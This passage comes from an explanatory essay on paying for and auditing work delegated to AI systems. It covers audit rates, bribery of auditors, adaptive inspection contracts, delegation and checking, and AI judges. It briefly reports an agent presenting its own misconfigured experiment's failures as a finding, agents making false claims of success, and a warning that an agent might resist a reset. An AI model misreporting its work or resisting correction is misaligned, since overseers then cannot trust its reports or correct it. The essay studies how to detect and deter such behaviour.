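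Stakes need the same protection. Gonka can still slash a stake up to one epoch after the worker asks to withdraw it, and Inference.net's test network doesn't let suspended workers withdraw. These delays have to be longer than the slowest audit, including any appeal.

### When the auditor can be bought

These calculations all assume honest auditors, and rare audits with large penalties make that assumption harder to defend. In the example with 2,000 jobs a day, a caught worker would lose 5.6 million. It would lose less by paying the auditor 1 million to approve the result, and the auditor might otherwise earn only 200 for the check. A higher audit rate with a smaller forfeit would deter the same cheating and reduce the largest bribe worth paying.

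Lin and Zhang's market uses a public random number to select jobs for audit. This lets outsiders notice if the operator skips a selected job, but not if an auditor approves a wrong result. Requiring a second, independent auditor to approve each result makes bribery harder but doubles the cost of each audit.

EigenAI (Alves and colleagues) sends disputes to a committee, and the worker's result stands only if two thirds of the members confirm it. This makes it hard to get a false result approved, but members with slightly more than a third of the votes could get an honest worker's stake slashed, and they would profit because verifiers share the slashed stake. EigenAI relies on at least two thirds of the stake behind the verifiers being honest, and on identical hardware, which makes the right answer unambiguous.

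The operator of a market may also be tempted to cheat. If one company holds the earnings, runs the audits and keeps what workers forfeit, it gains 5.6 million by falsely accusing the same busy worker. Lin and Zhang want independent parties to take over the records, then the audits and finally the payments, and they acknowledge that until then workers depend on the operator's honesty. On BeeNet, the operator still runs the audits.

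Eisele and colleagues rely on repeated dealing to keep mediators honest. A mediator that colludes with the buyer can take an honest worker's deposit, but that worker will never accept that mediator again, so the mediator can cheat each worker only once. They assume that the lost business outweighs the gain and leave the proof for later work. The assumption is plausible for a mediator with a few large customers. In an open market with thousands of newcomers, a dishonest mediator could keep finding new victims unless the old ones could warn them.

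## Auditing work that has no single right answer

The audits described so far compare a result with a reference, such as a second run, a committed record or a proof. A summary, a code change or a research report has no such reference. Two honest workers would write different summaries, and both could be good. Re-running the model can confirm that it wrote the summary, but not that the summary is accurate. A principal who pays for quality therefore has to grade the work, and grades are uncertain.

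More reliable grades usually cost more. The research organisation RAND describes expert human grading as costly and slow, and notes that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test of AI agents on freelance projects in which human evaluators compare every result with a paid professional's. Even human graders of professional tasks agreed about quality only 70% of the time, according to the podcast Justified Posteriors.

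### What an unreliable grade costs

Suppose the contracted model costs the worker 400 per job and a substitute costs 100, so the gain from cheating, g, is 300. A free check, such as a keyword search, passes 80% of the contracted model's answers and 40% of the substitute's. The detection rate d is therefore 60% and the false-flag rate f is 20%. If the principal checks every answer, pays r for each one that passes, and can't collect a fine, deterrence requires (d − f)r ≥ g, so r must be at least 750. At that rate, an honest worker passes 80% of the time and receives an average of 600 for work that costs it 400.

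A human grader who passes 90% of the contracted model's answers and 10% of the substitute's would cut the average payment by 200 per job, to 400. Grading every answer is therefore worthwhile only if a grade costs less than 200. A fine of 200 would save as much with the free check alone, but many workers have no assets the principal could take.

### Buying a second opinion only when it helps

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts for workers that can't be fined. The principal announces which results of a free first check will lead it to buy a costly second evaluation, and what it will pay for each combination of results. The worker then chooses a model, and the principal sees the first result and buys the second evaluation if the contract calls for it.

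In the example, suppose that the human grader's mistakes are unrelated to those of the free check. The total cost per job then depends on when the principal hires the grader and on the audit cost γ, the price of one grade:

| When the principal hires the grader | Average payment to an honest worker | Total if γ = 50 | Total if γ = 300 | Total if γ = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
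| For every answer | 400 | 450 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Only if the answer passes the free check | 400 | 440 | 640 | 1,120 |
| Only if the answer fails the free check | 450 | 460 | 510 | 630 |

Grading only the answers that pass the free check is cheapest when γ is low. Once γ exceeds about 83, grading only the failures is cheaper, because an honest worker fails the check on only 20% of jobs. When γ exceeds 750, the principal should rely on the free check alone.

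The contract that grades failures pays nothing for passing the free check and 2,500 for failing it and then satisfying the grader. An honest worker fails the check and then satisfies the grader three times as often as a cheating one (18% of jobs against 6%), but passes the check only twice as often. However, a worker that understood the contract would fail the free check on purpose. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of manipulation. A principal that expects it can grade only the passes, which is better than using the free check alone as long as a grade costs less than 250.

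### When inspection uses up the whole gain

Saig and colleagues' Example 3.1 shows that the principal can gain nothing from a profitable job. In the units used here, the work costs the worker 400 and is worth 800 to the principal, so the two could share a gain of 400. The first check reveals nothing, but a second evaluation, costing 400, reveals for certain whether the worker did the job.

Without the second evaluation, the worker is paid the same whether or not it works, so it does nothing. If the principal adds the evaluation, it spends 400 on inspection and 400 on the worker, which together equal the value of the work, so the principal gains nothing in either case. In ordinary contract models without inspection costs, paying the worker a share of the result always leaves the principal with part of the gain.

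The principal can recover most of the 400 by inspecting at random. If it inspects with probability λ and pays only for work that passes an inspection, it has to offer 400/λ to give an honest worker an average of 400:

| Audit rate | Payment for passing | Average cost of inspections | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 50% | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 40 | 360 |
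| 1% | 40,000 | 4 | 396 |

The principal can always gain more by inspecting less and paying more. Its gain approaches 400 but never reaches it, because a worker that faces no inspections won't work. There is therefore no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the principal would need the second evaluation even if it were free (Theorem 5.1).

Paying a large sum for one job in a hundred, and nothing for the rest, follows the same logic as Becker's very high fine with a tiny chance of conviction. Becker's fine is limited by the worker's wealth, whereas this payment is limited by the buyer's. Few buyers could pay 40,000 for a job worth 800, and a worker that disliked risk even slightly would refuse these terms.

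### Two restrictions that restore a best contract

Saig and colleagues show that either of two restrictions guarantees that a best contract exists (Theorem 5.3). One is that the principal can commit to its payments but not to its audit rate. As in Jost's scheme, random inspection is then believable only if the principal spends the same whether or not it inspects. In Example 3.1, the payment for uninspected work must therefore equal the payment for passing plus 400. The payment for passing must be at least 400, so the principal spends at least 800 either way and again gains nothing.

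Under the other restriction, work that passes an inspection never earns more than uninspected work. This suits code reviews, where a closer look is more likely to find faults than hidden merits. A low audit rate then becomes expensive, because the principal must also pay the high reward for passing on every uninspected job. In the example, the total cost is 400/λ + 400λ, which falls to its minimum of 800 when the principal inspects everything (λ = 1).

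Random inspection does help under this second restriction if an inspection costs more than the work. The best contract is then Pham and colleagues' single-fee contract without a fine. When an inspection costs 1,200, this contract costs 1,386 per job, compared with 1,600 for inspecting every job.

In general, random inspection under either restriction never costs the principal more than the best fixed policy, and sometimes costs less. The saving can't exceed the cost of inspecting every result, even with unlimited rewards.

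### How hard it is to find the best contract

Once the principal has decided which results of the first check to inspect, a computer can quickly find the best payments. Choosing those results is harder because there are about 10¹⁵ possible choices if the first check gives a score from 1 to 50.

Saig and colleagues identify two situations in which the calculation stays manageable. The first is when the worker can choose among only a few models, because at least one best contract then inspects no more of the possible first scores than there are models. With three models and 50 possible scores, that leaves 20,876 sets of scores to try. The second is when the two evaluations are independent and the principal wants the most expensive model. Both results assume that higher scores are relatively more likely to come from costlier models.

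Outside these situations, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Even guaranteeing the principal a fixed fraction of the best possible gain is NP-hard. The proof uses a road map on which each road represents a way to cheat. The first check selects a random junction, and inspecting that junction reveals any cheating on the roads that meet there. To deter all cheating with as little inspection as possible, the principal has to find the smallest set of junctions that touches every road, which is a well-known hard problem.

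Most buyers can avoid this difficulty by using a first check with two possible results. They then have only four inspection policies to compare, however many models the worker could use.

### Two experiments with benchmark data

Saig and colleagues first applied their method to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions with graded answers. The worker could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free check tested whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the second evaluation was a human comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answer. They assumed that an answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the principal.

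Under the best contract, the principal sends short answers for comparison and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. It pays $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. Short answers are more likely to come from GPT-4o, because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, tends to write more. The contract leads the worker to use GPT-4o and leaves the principal with $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the first result. The provider can also gain, because GPT-4o is worth paying for only if the principal can inspect.

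The second experiment used the success rates of six OpenAI models on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs with tests that show whether a repair works. The principal ran two tests and could then pay for a larger suite of eight. As the price of a test rose, the best policy changed from buying the larger suite when both initial tests passed, to buying it when both failed, to never buying it. The best policy in the grading example above changes in the same way. When the team varied the size of both suites, three initial tests and 17 further ones worked best.

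Both experiments are calculations from existing scores, and no provider chose a model in response to a contract. A provider that knew the rules could train a cheap model to write answers of whatever length paid best. Saig and colleagues consider human comparisons and software tests much harder to manipulate than a length rule.

### People who delegate to AI and check its work

The worker may be a person who passes the job to an AI system and decides how carefully to check the output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. The worker can do the job by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. More checking finds more errors but takes more effort, and a worker who finds an error redoes the job.

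In their illustration, the worker gets 75% of jobs right by hand and the AI system gets 65% right. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the principal. Take a worker for whom doing the job by hand costs 1.35 and checking as thoroughly as possible costs 1. The outcome depends on how good the worker is at spotting the AI system's errors:

| Share of AI errors the worker could find at full effort | What the worker chooses | Jobs done right | Value to the principal |
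|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | Does the job by hand | 75% | 7.1 |
| 29.6% | Delegates and finds 14% of errors | 69% | 5.7 |
| 80% | Delegates and finds 72% of errors | 84% | 9.5 |

A worker who is one percentage point better at finding errors therefore delivers noticeably worse work. At some point between the first two rows, the worker is indifferent between doing the job by hand and delegating it, because the saved effort makes up for the extra errors. The principal is not indifferent, because it loses almost twice as much from each error as the worker does. Workers who are much better at checking deliver better work by delegating than they could by hand.

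A better AI system can cause the same kind of drop. If its success rate rises from 65% to 66%, a worker who can't spot any errors switches from doing the job by hand to delegating it without checking. The share of jobs done right then falls from 75% to 66%.

The sudden change depends partly on the assumption that the worker's gain rises in proportion to the share of jobs delegated, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues also consider a version in which heavy reliance on AI has growing drawbacks for the worker. The change is then gradual, but some workers still delegate more than the principal would like. Rewarding workers for checking reduces this problem if the principal can observe the checking.

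The evidence from real work is thin. Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician who read 38 patient cases with and without AI. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI help, and the AI system alone got 14. AI help cut the average time per case by about a third. These results fit the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues use the data only to illustrate how to estimate their parameters.

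### AI systems as judges

An AI judge costs far less than a human expert, but it may favour work that resembles its own. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more biased. Replacing the judge with a newer model therefore won't necessarily remove the bias.

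This favouritism can be expensive. In the example with the free check, suppose the principal instead uses an AI judge that is the same model as the worker's cheap substitute. If the judge passes 60% of the substitute's answers instead of 40%, d − f falls from 40% to 20%. The payment needed for each pass doubles to 1,500, and an honest worker's average pay rises from 600 to 1,200. The principal should choose a judge unrelated to the likely substitutes, and can estimate d and f by giving the judge work that human experts have already graded.

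Some errors are also hard for any judge to see in the finished work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limits so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A judge that read only the report could have found it convincing. The two best models in that round met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met Epoch's standard either. An average score can therefore be a poor guide to what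 a principal should pay, since a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

### Whom a fine deters

A provider that serves a cheaper model keeps the savings and pays the fine, so the deterrence condition describes its choice directly. An AI agent that skips part of a job, however, usually keeps no savings and owns nothing the principal could take. The fine falls on the company that runs the agent. The company can respond by using a better model or checking more of the agent's work, but the fine may not affect what the agent does during a job.

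Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes rewarding an agent that has a good record with a stronger model, more computing time or more freedom to act. Permissions start with reading files, then extend to drafting documents, sending messages and finally spending money, which always needs a person's approval. The agent earns promotion through results that the principal has verified, and loses it after a verified incident. Su argues that a reward counts as an incentive only if it depends on verified results and changes what the agent can do or receives, so a promise in a prompt does not count.

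Su tested such promises on 60 short tasks with answers that a program could check. A small model completed 54 of them with an ordinary prompt and 52 with a prompt saying that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.62). Most of the tasks were too easy to show an improvement, so a modest effect remains possible. The bonus also existed only in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to pay it could use.

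Another part of the experiment sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger token budget, and gave every failed task a second attempt with feedback. Success rose to 100%, including on scheduling tasks, where the small model had succeeded 60% of the time. Each task cost 4.8 times as much. These changes would help whether or not a model responds to incentives, so the result doesn't show whether incentives motivated the model. The paper's abstract gives a p-value of 0.008 for the improvement in scheduling, but the main text gives that value for all tasks under the prompt that promised a bonus.

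Su tested the full system of rewards in a simulation, where it cut the share of false claims of success from 33% to 11.5%. But a formula made the simulated agent respond to rewards, so the simulation can't show that real agents would. Most of the financial benefit came from matching each task to a suitable model. Removing this matching cut the value per unit of cost by 79%, while removing the reward for long service changed it by only 0.1%.

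Penalties can change a model's behaviour during training, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment described earlier, because training adjusts the model's weights. A deployed agent usually has fixed weights, so a fine can affect its behaviour only through its instructions, its memory or the people who run it. Su warns that an agent that did value its continued operation might try to protect it, for example by resisting a reset.

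Limits on permissions work even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives. If an agent needs a person's approval to send a payment it has drafted, it can still get the amount wrong, but the person has a chance to catch the mistake before any money moves.
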